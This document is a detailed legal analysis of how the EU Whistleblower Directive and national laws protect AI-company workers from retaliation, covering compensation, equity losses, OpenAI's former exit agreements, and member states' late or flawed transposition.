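A worker who suffers retaliation can bring a claim before a national court or other authority. Under the Directive, she has to show that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, and her employer must then prove that it had good grounds for its decision. If it can't, she is entitled to full compensation, and the employer should face a penalty. But many national laws weaken these rules, and an AI company can punish someone in ways that are hard to prove or to value in money.

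### What counts as retaliation

Article 19 of the Directive bans "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts, and gives fifteen examples. These include dismissal, demotion, poor performance reviews, ostracism, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. The list is not exhaustive, so a worker can also complain about treatment it does not mention.

Treatment counts as retaliation only if a report prompted it, so under the recitals employers may make decisions about staff for other reasons. For example, an evaluator who reports a skipped test can still be included in layoffs that managers planned months earlier.

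The Government Accountability Project found that protection in Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland and Belgium's public sector begins only when a worker submits a formal report. An engineer there who asks colleagues to confirm that a test is missing could lose her job before she is protected.

### A dismissal in Dublin

Suppose the engineer at the Irish subsidiary reports internally on 12 January 2027 that nobody has done the required adversarial testing. The company acknowledges her report on 15 January, releases the model on 1 March and dismisses her on 10 May for poor performance.

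A worker who is dismissed after making a report can use the acknowledgement of her report to prove that she made it, and the dismissal letter to prove the detriment. She must also meet the Directive's ordinary conditions, which include having had reasonable grounds to believe that what she reported was true. She does not have to prove that anyone wanted revenge.

**What the company must prove.** Under Article 21(5), the court then presumes that the company dismissed her because of the report, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under the stricter wording of Recital 93, the company should show that the dismissal was "not linked in any way" to the report.

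The difference could decide the case. For example, the company might audit her expenses after her report and find that she once claimed the same taxi fare twice. That might justify disciplining her, but nobody would have looked without the report. The recital's reading is better because the Directive defines retaliation as treatment prompted by a report.

The company's best evidence would date from before 12 January, such as written warnings or a plan to close her team. A poor review from March would be weak evidence, since Article 19 lists negative performance assessments as a form of retaliation. The company could also show that the manager who dismissed her did not know about the report, which is plausible if the channel kept her identity confidential.

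A colleague who helped her would be in a weaker position if the company dismissed him too. He has a right to remedies, but the presumption of retaliation in Article 21(5) mentions only the reporting person. Unless Irish law goes further, he might have to prove that he was dismissed for helping her.

**Interim relief.** Article 21(6) requires access to interim relief while a case is under way, "in accordance with national law". Under Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, the engineer has until 31 May, 21 days from her dismissal, to apply to the Circuit Court. She has to show that she probably has substantial grounds for arguing that her report was the main reason for the dismissal. If the company refuses to take her back, the court can order it to keep paying her until the case ends.

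**Compensation.** Article 21(8) requires remedies and "full compensation" in accordance with national law. The recitals mention reinstatement, lost wages, future loss of income, the cost of changing occupation, legal and medical expenses, and pain and suffering. They also warn that large organisations may systematically pay compensation instead of reinstating people if allowed to. A developer worth hundreds of billions of euros could easily afford to remove its critics this way.

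Article 23 of the Whistleblower Directive requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for anyone who retaliates, hinders a report, brings vexatious lawsuits against a whistleblower or unlawfully reveals her identity. In Ireland, retaliation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000. The fine goes to the state, so a whistleblower needs to bring her own claim to recover her losses.

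A criminal case is also harder to win than a claim for compensation. NEIWA notes that indirect retaliation is especially difficult to prove in countries that treat it as a criminal offence. Under Article 22, the people a worker accuses have the right to the presumption of innocence, a fair trial and access to their file. The worker faces a penalty only if she knowingly reported false information.

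The researcher in the lawful-risk case could take the same steps in Ireland if a court accepted that the model endangered people. In Germany, she would probably have no presumption in her favour.

### Retaliation at AI companies

AI companies can punish staff in ways that the Directive's drafters probably did not have in mind. The presumption of retaliation helps a worker show why the company acted, but she still has to show what it did and that this harmed her. The table gives the closest items in Article 19 and a rough estimate of how hard each claim would be.

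| What the company does | Closest item in Article 19 | How to value the loss | How hard to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancels unvested equity | Dismissal (a) or financial loss (k) | Shares that would have vested, at a recent price, minus a discount for the chance that she would have left | Easy after a dismissal; harder if the company only makes smaller grants |
| Takes back vested equity | Financial penalty (f) | Value of the shares | Easy |
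| Excludes her from a share sale | Unfair treatment (h) or financial loss (k) | Sale price minus what the shares are worth at her next chance to sell | Easy if similar colleagues could sell |
| Cuts her access to models or computing power | Transfer of duties (c) or unfair treatment (h) | Little direct loss, so restoring access is a better remedy | Moderate, because the company can cite security |
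| Moves her off safety work | Transfer of duties (c) or demotion (b) | Damage to her career, often with no loss of pay | Hard, because AI teams reorganise often |
| Does not renew a contractor | Non-renewal (j) for temporary employees; loss of business (k) for the self-employed | Pay or fees for the likely length of the renewal | Hard, unless renewals were routine |
| Uses her work visa as leverage | Coercion or intimidation (g), then dismissal (a) | Lost pay and the cost of moving | Easy with a written threat, hard with a verbal hint |
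| Gets other companies to reject her | Blacklisting (l), or a negative reference (e) | Income lost while she cannot work in the field | Very hard |

**Equity.** For many AI workers, unvested shares are worth more than their salary. If the engineer in Dublin has 4,000 shares due to vest over the next two years, and colleagues recently sold theirs for €250 each, her shares are worth €1 million. A court might reduce that to €800,000 if it thought there was a 20% chance she would have left anyway. It would probably also deduct any equity she received from a new employer.

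The date used to value her shares could matter more than anything else in the case. If the share price doubles before the judgment, she will argue that only compensation at the new price would put her where she would have been without the dismissal. The company will answer that she might have sold her shares as soon as they vested. Her past share sales would be useful evidence of what she would have done.

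National caps on compensation are another obstacle. Irish law limits compensation for this kind of dismissal to five years' pay. If her salary is €150,000 and the court does not count shares as pay, the cap is €750,000, which is less than her equity alone. In *Marshall* (1993), a sex discrimination case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a fixed cap was incompatible with a right to adequate compensation for a discriminatory dismissal. The same reasoning should arguably apply to full compensation under the Directive, but the company can cite the words "in accordance with national law" to defend the cap.

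The American parent company usually issues the worker's shares, rather than the Irish subsidiary that employs her. In principle, this should not defeat her claim, because Article 21(5) puts the burden of proof on whoever took the detrimental measure.

**Share sales.** Staff at private companies can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. If a developer bars a whistleblower from selling 1,000 shares at €250 and the price falls to €150 by the next sale, she loses €100,000. If the price rises to €400, she loses little except the use of the money in the meantime, though she may have to postpone buying a house. In both cases, the exclusion is retaliation and the employer should face a penalty.

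**Access and reassignment.** A safety researcher who loses access to the newest model may keep her title and salary but have no useful work to do. Sometimes the company will have a good reason to restrict her access, such as her copying thousands of files unrelated to her report. Its explanation is less convincing if she used only the files she needed and colleagues in the same role kept their access. Money is a poor remedy here, so she should ask the court to restore her access or her former duties.

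Article 19's list of prohibited retaliation includes the non-renewal of temporary employment contracts and the early termination of contracts for services. A freelance red-teamer whose contract expires fits neither category, because she is not an employee and her contract was not ended early. She can rely on "loss of business", which is also listed, or argue that the list is not exhaustive. Her claim would be much stronger if the developer had renewed her contract six times and stopped two weeks after her report.

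An engineer from India who works in Munich on an EU Blue Card, a residence permit for skilled workers, may have to leave the country before a court hears her case. Under EU rules, a holder who loses her job generally has three months to find another, or six if she has held the card for at least two years. Suing her employer does not extend this period. If her manager reminds her of this deadline after she raises a concern, he may already be retaliating, because Article 19 of the Whistleblower Directive covers threats. She should write down what he said and when.

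Interim relief could matter more to her than compensation, because keeping her job would also protect her right to stay in the country. But the Government Accountability Project gave Germany's framework no points for interim relief.

Article 19 of the Whistleblower Directive describes blacklisting as based on a formal or informal agreement across a sector or industry. A specialist in testing models for biological risks may have only a few potential employers, whose staff often know each other. If her former manager sends one private message about her to a friend at another company, that is probably not an agreement, but it could count as harm to her reputation, which Article 19 also lists as retaliation.

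She may never learn that the message exists. EU data protection law lets her ask a company for the personal data it holds about her, which can include recruiters' notes, but a phone call may leave no record. Even with evidence, she would have to show that she had a realistic chance of getting the job. A court could award her the income she lost during a reasonable job search, but would find it much harder to value the loss of a whole career in AI safety.

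### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known dispute about equity and silence at an AI company was over exit agreements, not retaliation for a report. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

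OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises. The next month, after criticism that it could shut former staff out of share sales, OpenAI said they could take part on the same terms as current staff. In its 2026 policy on raising concerns, OpenAI tells workers they are always free to go to an outside authority.

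Under the Directive, an exit agreement like this would be hard to classify as retaliation, because the company presented it to people whether or not they had reported anything. It fits better under Article 23's penalties for hindering reports, and the Directive's ban on waivers would stop the company from enforcing it against a protected report. If a developer today cancelled a former employee's shares because she had reported a breach to the AI Office, that would be much easier to classify as retaliation.

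Kokotajlo's choice still shows how effective such a threat can be. A worker has to make her decision about speaking before any court has ruled on the clause, and with most of her savings at stake, even a small chance of losing may keep her silent.

### How well do the remedies work?

The Government Accountability Project studied all 27 national frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that countries do much better at defining who is protected than at helping people who have faced retaliation. Fourteen countries scored zero on the burden of proof, ten on interim relief and seven on compensation, where zero means that a country did not meet the standard even partially. Fifteen did not clearly guarantee that workers could get their former position back, and eleven lacked effective sanctions.

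The table shows the scores for six countries.

| Country | Burden of proof | Interim relief | Compensation | Personal accountability for retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden have laws that could protect a researcher who reports a risk that breaks no law, but all four score zero on the burden of proof. A broad definition of what people can report may not help her much if she struggles to prove why she lost her job.

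The burden-of-proof scores may be too harsh, however. The study criticises laws that let an employer win by showing justified reasons, but Article 21(5) itself refers to "duly justified grounds". The stricter test comes from the recital, so a country could follow the article closely and still score zero. The study also assesses laws, not case outcomes, and it is not always consistent. Sweden and Slovakia get full marks for interim relief, but an annex lists both as countries where it is missing or limited.

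An older count by EU Whistleblowing Monitor, in *EU Whistleblower Protection*, found that 11 countries guaranteed both full financial compensation and other remedies, such as reinstatement. The Government Accountability Project gave only seven countries full marks for compensation. Different criteria probably explain much of the gap. By either count, most member states fall short of what the Directive requires.

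Evidence from real cases is more limited, but it points the same way. *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) draws on case law and the work of national authorities, with contributions from 19 national experts. According to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026), that study found that reinstatement is rare and that compensation is often slow, capped or hard to obtain. Many laws copy the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without making sure that the burden actually shifts to the employer.

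Penalties for violating whistleblowers' rights ranged from €15 to €1 million, but authorities rarely imposed them and usually chose amounts near the lower end. Even the highest penalty is small for a frontier developer. A model provider with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million for breaching the AI Act, which is 300 times the highest penalty for retaliating against the person who reported the breach.

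NEIWA's members, who deal with these cases in the national authorities, see similar problems. Many authorities cannot fine an employer that retaliates, and it is often unclear whether they may intervene in court on a whistleblower's behalf. Ten members commented on protection and support, and several focused on the time between the retaliation and a judge's first decision, when the worker has no effective protection. One suggested recognising a person's whistleblower status as soon as they report, so that protection starts before the employer acts. The comments are anonymous and do not show how common each problem is.

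The Whistleblowing International Network's *Needs Analysis Report*, part of the VoiceGuard project, draws on interviews with 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers, judges and psychologists, in six member states. According to Nowers's summary, retaliation was rarely a straightforward dismissal. Isolation, bullying and blacklisting were more typical, and employment law deals with them less well. Some courts award legal costs below market rates, so a whistleblower who wins can still lose money.

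In Luxembourg, 60% of respondents felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. Nowers takes this as a sign that effective protection is achievable and that local culture explains much of the failure elsewhere. That may be right, but the study included so few whistleblowers that a handful of people could have determined the percentages. Luxembourg also scored zero on the burden of proof, interim relief and compensation in the Government Accountability Project's study, so those parts of its law probably contributed little to the good experiences there.

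Short time limits are another problem. A worker in Germany usually has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, which leaves little time to find a lawyer who knows both whistleblower law and the AI Act. The Government Accountability Project also names Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain as countries that restrict how long protection or enforcement lasts. Some of these limits start after two years, and others when an investigation ends. AI companies often grant equity that vests over about four years, so managers could wait until protection has expired and then leave a whistleblower out of the next round of grants.

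A worker who is thinking about reporting should keep her past performance reviews, equity statements and contract somewhere she can lawfully reach if she loses access to her work account. She should also find out the deadline for interim relief before she reports, because it may be only three weeks after a dismissal.

### Money and support

The Directive does not require rewards for reporting. At best, full compensation puts a worker in the position she would have been in if her employer had not retaliated.

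Besides help from authorities, Article 20 requires member states to provide free, independent information and advice, and legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil cases. Legal aid in other proceedings depends on national law. Under Article 20(2), member states "may" provide financial assistance and psychological support, but they don't have to. NEIWA wants both to become compulsory, and reports very positive feedback from the few countries that already offer support. Some of its members suggest using the fines imposed on employers for retaliation to fund compensation.

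France goes further than the Directive requires. A whistleblower who challenges retaliation can ask the judge to order her employer to advance her legal costs. If the report has seriously damaged her finances, the judge can also order an advance for living expenses, and can decide at any point that she keeps the money even if she loses. An employment tribunal can make the employer top up her training account, which helps if she has to change careers. She can also ask the Défenseur des droits for an opinion on whether she qualifies as a whistleblower, though this can take six months.

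These rules would help a safety researcher in Paris whose company stops her salary and hires a large law firm. The company would have to help fund her case, so it would gain less from prolonging it. But she would still have to persuade a judge to order the advance, and it may be far less than she earned at the AI company.

Other countries offer different kinds of help. In Bulgaria, the external reporting authority can certify that a person qualifies for protection, which suspends the alleged retaliation until an inspection or court case is over. This would be especially valuable to a worker on a visa, because it could keep her employed while the authorities examine her case. Slovakia's whistleblower office can pay for a private lawyer. Spain's authorities can represent whistleblowers in court and provide financial and psychological support. No European country has combined all the functions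 that whistleblowers need, according to Transparency International's *Whistleblowing authorities in Europe*.

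## How well have member states carried out the Directive?

Every member state now has a whistleblower law, but most passed it late and none fully meets the Directive's standards. The EU's Court of Justice has fined six states a total of almost €46 million for delay. The Commission has done much less about laws that are in force but fall short. Those laws are the bigger problem for AI workers, because Article 87 of the AI Act depends on them.

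### Missed deadlines

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Directive. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had adopted complete measures and notified the European Commission by then. Eight more states followed in 2022 and thirteen in 2023. States had until 17 December 2023 to transpose the duty for companies with 50 to 249 workers to set up internal reporting channels. Estonia and Poland missed this deadline too.

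In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against the 24 states that had missed the main deadline. In March 2023 it took six of them to the Court of Justice: Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland. Estonia was the second to last state to adopt its law, in May 2024, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a site that tracks these laws. Poland was the last, in June. Del Monte and Faucheux (2024) confirm in a briefing for the European Parliament that every state had adopted a law by then.

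### How the Court set the fines

A state that breaks EU law normally faces a fine only if it loses one case, fails to comply with the judgment and then loses a second case. But if a state has not told the Commission how it transposed a directive, the Court of Justice of the European Union can impose a fine in its first judgment. The Court did this to all six states, as its *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) explains for the five it fined in March 2025.

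| State | Date of judgment | Lump sum | Daily penalty if the failure continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 25 April 2024 | €7,000,000 | €40,000 |
| Germany | 6 March 2025 | €34,000,000 | None |
| Czechia | 6 March 2025 | €2,300,000 | None |
| Hungary | 6 March 2025 | €1,750,000 | None |
| Estonia | 6 March 2025 | €500,000 | €1,500 |
| Luxembourg | 6 March 2025 | €375,000 | None |

The Commission proposes a fine, but the Court sets the amount after considering how serious the failure is, how long it lasted and how much the state can afford. Poland argued that its existing laws already met the Directive, but the Court found them insufficient, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing*. The Court considered the failure particularly serious because the Directive protects the public interest, and it chose a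 lump sum to deter Poland from similar failures.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected two of the Commission's practices for calculating penalties in the Polish judgment, *Case C-147/23* (2024). The Commission had automatically applied the same coefficient for seriousness whenever a state completely failed to transpose a directive, whatever the directive was about, and had counted a state's population when estimating what it could pay. The Commission's formula for capacity to pay now compares a state's GDP with the average for all member states.

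Germany had to pay about 90 times as much as Luxembourg, mostly because its economy is larger. Luxembourg transposed the Directive on 17 May 2023, according to Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive*, and Germany's law took effect only about six weeks later.

Daily penalties apply only while the failure continues after the judgment. Poland adopted its law within two months of the judgment against it. Estonia's law had been in force for about six months when the Court ruled, so Estonia may never have owed the daily penalty. However, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor described the penalty as continuing.

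### Faulty laws and the Commission's 2024 report

The shortcut does not cover a state that notifies a complete but faulty law. The Commission has to prove each defect in a first case, and can ask for a fine only if the state loses and still does not fix its law. A government therefore runs less financial risk by passing a weak law on time than by passing a good one late.

In July 2024 the Commission published its assessment of the laws that member states had declared complete by 17 December 2023. It found that the main provisions were in place everywhere, but that states had made errors in transposing almost every part of the Directive. The table gives examples of these errors and shows how they could affect an AI worker.

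| Type of defect | What the Commission found | Possible effect on an AI worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Several states left out EU laws that lawmakers had added to the Directive's Annex | The state may also overlook the AI Act, which is not in the Annex |
| Conditions for protection | Some states did not expressly protect people who report to EU institutions | An engineer who reports to the AI Office has a weaker claim |
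| External channels | About half the states made mistakes in transposing the rules on forwarding misdirected reports | A report about a model's safety tests may sit in the wrong office |
| Retaliation | Several states did not prohibit threats and attempts | A manager can threaten to cancel an evaluator's equity without breaking the whistleblower law |
| Liability | Most states narrowed the defence against lawsuits, for example by excluding facilitators or public disclosures | A company can sue the colleague who helped with a report |
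| Penalties | Several states set penalties that seem too low to deter anyone | A large developer can treat the fine as a minor cost |

The scope defect is the most worrying for AI workers. By 2024, EU lawmakers had added four laws to the Annex, on crowdfunding, large online platforms, crypto-assets and fluorinated greenhouse gases, but some states had failed to protect reports about breaches of them. A state that overlooked a change to the Annex could easily overlook Article 87, which is in the AI Act rather than the Directive. However, the Commission found that a few states protect reports about any breach of EU law, so their laws cover the AI Act without an amendment.

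The report examines what the laws say but not how they work in practice, because the Commission thought it was too early to judge that. It also describes most defects as affecting "several" or "a few" states without naming them, so a worker cannot use it to find out what is wrong with her own country's law.

### Two studies from April 2026

The Government Accountability Project worked with the Whistleblowing International Network to assess all 27 national frameworks against 20 standards, and it named the countries. It based the standards on the Directive and on wider human rights and anti-corruption norms. A country received one point for substantially meeting a standard, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. The average score was 14.2 out of 20, and every country scored between 10 and 18.

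That is a clear improvement on the same organisation's assessment of 13 member states against a 2018 baseline, in which scores ranged from 1 to 16. In 2026, countries did best on the range of people their laws protect, together earning 94% of the available points.

The table compares the scores of ten countries with the year in which they completed their laws.

| Country | Complete law | Score out of 20 |
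| --- | --- | --- |
| Romania | 2022 | 18 |
| Ireland | 2022 | 16.5 |
| Spain | 2023 | 16.5 |
| France | 2022 | 16 |
| Malta | By the 2021 deadline | 15.5 |
| Poland | 2024 | 14 |
| Sweden | By the 2021 deadline | 13 |
| Netherlands | 2023 | 12 |
| Portugal | By the 2021 deadline | 11.5 |
| Germany | 2023 | 10 |

Countries that carried out the Directive sooner did not necessarily do it better. Two of the three that met the deadline scored below average, while Poland, which finished last, scored close to the average.

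The total is also a poor guide for an individual worker, because every standard counts equally. A country gains as much from publicising its rules as from making employers prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. Romania tied with Cyprus for first place but scored zero on the burden of proof. Germany came last, largely because of its rules on proof and remedies, but its statute now names the AI Act. An engineer who reports a missing risk assessment may therefore find it easier to show that her report is covered in Germany than in a higher-scoring country whose list of covered laws is outdated.

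Countries scored lowest on protecting what the study calls duty speech, meaning disclosures that people make as part of their ordinary work. They earned only 15% of the available points. Many AI safety staff make such disclosures, because their job is to find problems and tell managers about them. If an evaluator wrote in a routine test report that a model's safeguards had failed, and her manager then removed her from the team, she would have no protection in most member states unless she had also used an official reporting channel. The low score may partly reflect the Directive itself, which also links protection to official channels.

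In their study for Transparency International, which did not score countries, Rebegea and Terracol found weak remedies, fragmented authorities with too few resources, and patchy access to independent advice. Nowers, a contributor to the study, says authorities are processing few formally recognised whistleblower reports, which suggests that people don't know about the system, can't get advice or fall outside narrow interpretations of the law.

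Low numbers are hard to interpret, because companies may also be solving problems internally. There are also some encouraging signs. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that internal channels have become much more common, that reporting has increased in some countries, and that some courts have interpreted protection generously where the national statute falls short.

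### Has the Commission enforced the content?

By April 2026, the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the substantive failings it identified in its 2024 report, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission appears to have taken none since.

Heise's *Late whistleblower protection* describes a complaint that the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk made to the Commission in September 2023, alleging that the new German law violated the Directive on 12 points. One alleged violation was that whistleblowers had no right to compensation for non-material harm, such as distress. A Hungarian group has also complained to the Commission about its country's law.

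*The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026), an analysis by the human rights nonprofit Just Access, illustrates what a defect can look like in practice with the case of Bence Szabó, a Hungarian police investigator. In 2025, Szabó began to suspect that an intelligence agency was using a child abuse case as cover for infiltrating an opposition party's IT system. His superiors dismissed or ignored his warnings, and in March 2026 he went public in a video interview. He lost his job, and the authorities opened a criminal case against him.

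Hungarian law protected Szabó's internal warnings but not the interview, because it does not protect people who disclose information through the media. Just Access considers this contrary to the Directive, but concludes that the Directive would not have covered Szabó anyway because he was not reporting a breach of EU law. The gap could still harm an engineer in Budapest who reports to an authority that her company skipped a required safety test, is ignored, and then tells a newspaper. Hungarian law would not give her the protection that the Directive requires.

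The Commission has had more success with pressure outside the courts. Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended their original laws, and Nowers attributes several of these changes to the Commission's feedback or to conditions attached to EU recovery funds. The Commission reportedly withheld money from Slovakia and Romania over whistleblower protection. Withholding money can work faster than a lawsuit, but only if the state is still due to receive some.

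### Slovakia's whistleblower office

Slovakia had one of the EU's few dedicated whistleblower authorities. In December 2025 its parliament passed a government bill to abolish the office and replace it with a new body. The Constitutional Court suspended the law before it took effect. By April 2026 the government had abandoned the plan. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor attributes this to the court's suspension and to EU enforcement.

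The Slovak case is a partial exception to the Commission's inaction. The EU responded within months when the government openly tried to dismantle an institution, but a missing clause in a statute attracts less attention, even if it leaves more people unprotected.

It also shows how fragile the better national systems are. The Directive does not require a single, dedicated whistleblower office, so a government that wants to weaken one may be able to move its tasks elsewhere and argue that it still complies. AI workers who rely on a strong national authority therefore have some reason to follow politics as well as law.

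### The evaluation of the Directive

Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive has worked and whether it needs changes, including an extension to more EU laws. The Commission missed that date. It asked for initial evidence in August 2025 and received 74 submissions, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers. A public consultation followed from 28 January to 22 April 2026, and Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year.

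The evaluation was still under way on 27 November 2026, when the Commission's expert group discussed the preliminary findings of a study that will support it, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission. The group also discussed national statistics for 2024 and 2025, but these cannot show how well Article 87 works because it did not apply until August 2026.

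The EESC contributed its own evaluation in June, adopted by 203 votes with 5 abstentions (the European Economic and Social Committee's *Record of the Proceedings* (2026)). Drawing on visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, it concluded that transposition had generally clarified the law and strengthened reporting channels there, but that fear of retaliation, slow procedures and uneven protection still undermined confidence. It called for more money and training for the authorities, and for regular publication of data on reports and their outcomes.

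The committee also recommended exploring reporting channels that small companies could share, including across a whole sector. This could suit AI start-ups, because a shared channel could employ someone who understands model evaluations, which a company with 60 staff might not be able to afford. That person also would not work for the managers who approved the model's release.

### The risk of reopening the Directive

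Some of the Directive's strongest supporters do not want the EU to amend it. Nowers and Terracol fear that a revision would weaken it, because the EU is trying to reduce administrative burdens and the Commission's political composition has changed. They expect business groups to ask the EU to raise the threshold for compulsory internal reporting channels from 50 workers to 250. A developer's 80-person subsidiary in Munich would then no longer need a channel, and neither would most AI start-ups.

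Some argue that poor national laws and weak enforcement cause most of the harm, so the Commission should publish guidance and sue states whose laws fall short. This argument is persuasive where the Directive already requires the right result, as with the gap in Hungarian law.

The argument against revising the Directive is less persuasive where the Directive's own text is the problem. Nowers and Terracol acknowledge that its scope is too narrow in places and that "duly justified grounds", the phrase for what an employer must prove, is ambiguous. Avoiding a revision also has a drawback, because only an amendment could protect reports of risks that break no law in every member state.

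Adding the AI Act to the Annex would be much less risky. Other EU laws have amended the Annex without reopening the rest of the Directive, and the next amendment to the AI Act could do the same. National laws that refer to the current version of the Annex would then cover the AI Act automatically, and other governments would have a clear instruction to update their lists.

### What the record means for AI workers

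How well Article 87 protects a worker depends on the national law that implements it. If a country's statute covers neither AI Act breaches nor reports to EU bodies, an engineer fired after reporting to the AI Office may have to argue about the statute's scope before a court considers why her company fired her.

A whistleblower can complain to the Commission about her country's law, but this is unlikely to help her in time, and any resulting fine would go to the EU. More than three years passed between the Directive's deadline and the fines of March 2025. At the same pace, a state that failed to protect AI whistleblowers from 2 August 2026 would pay a fine in autumn 2029. It could take longer, because the faster procedure for fines covers only failures to notify measures transposing a directive, and Article 87 of the AI Act is part of a regulation.

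National governments can fix the gap much faster by updating their own statutes, as Germany did, without waiting for the Commission's evaluation.
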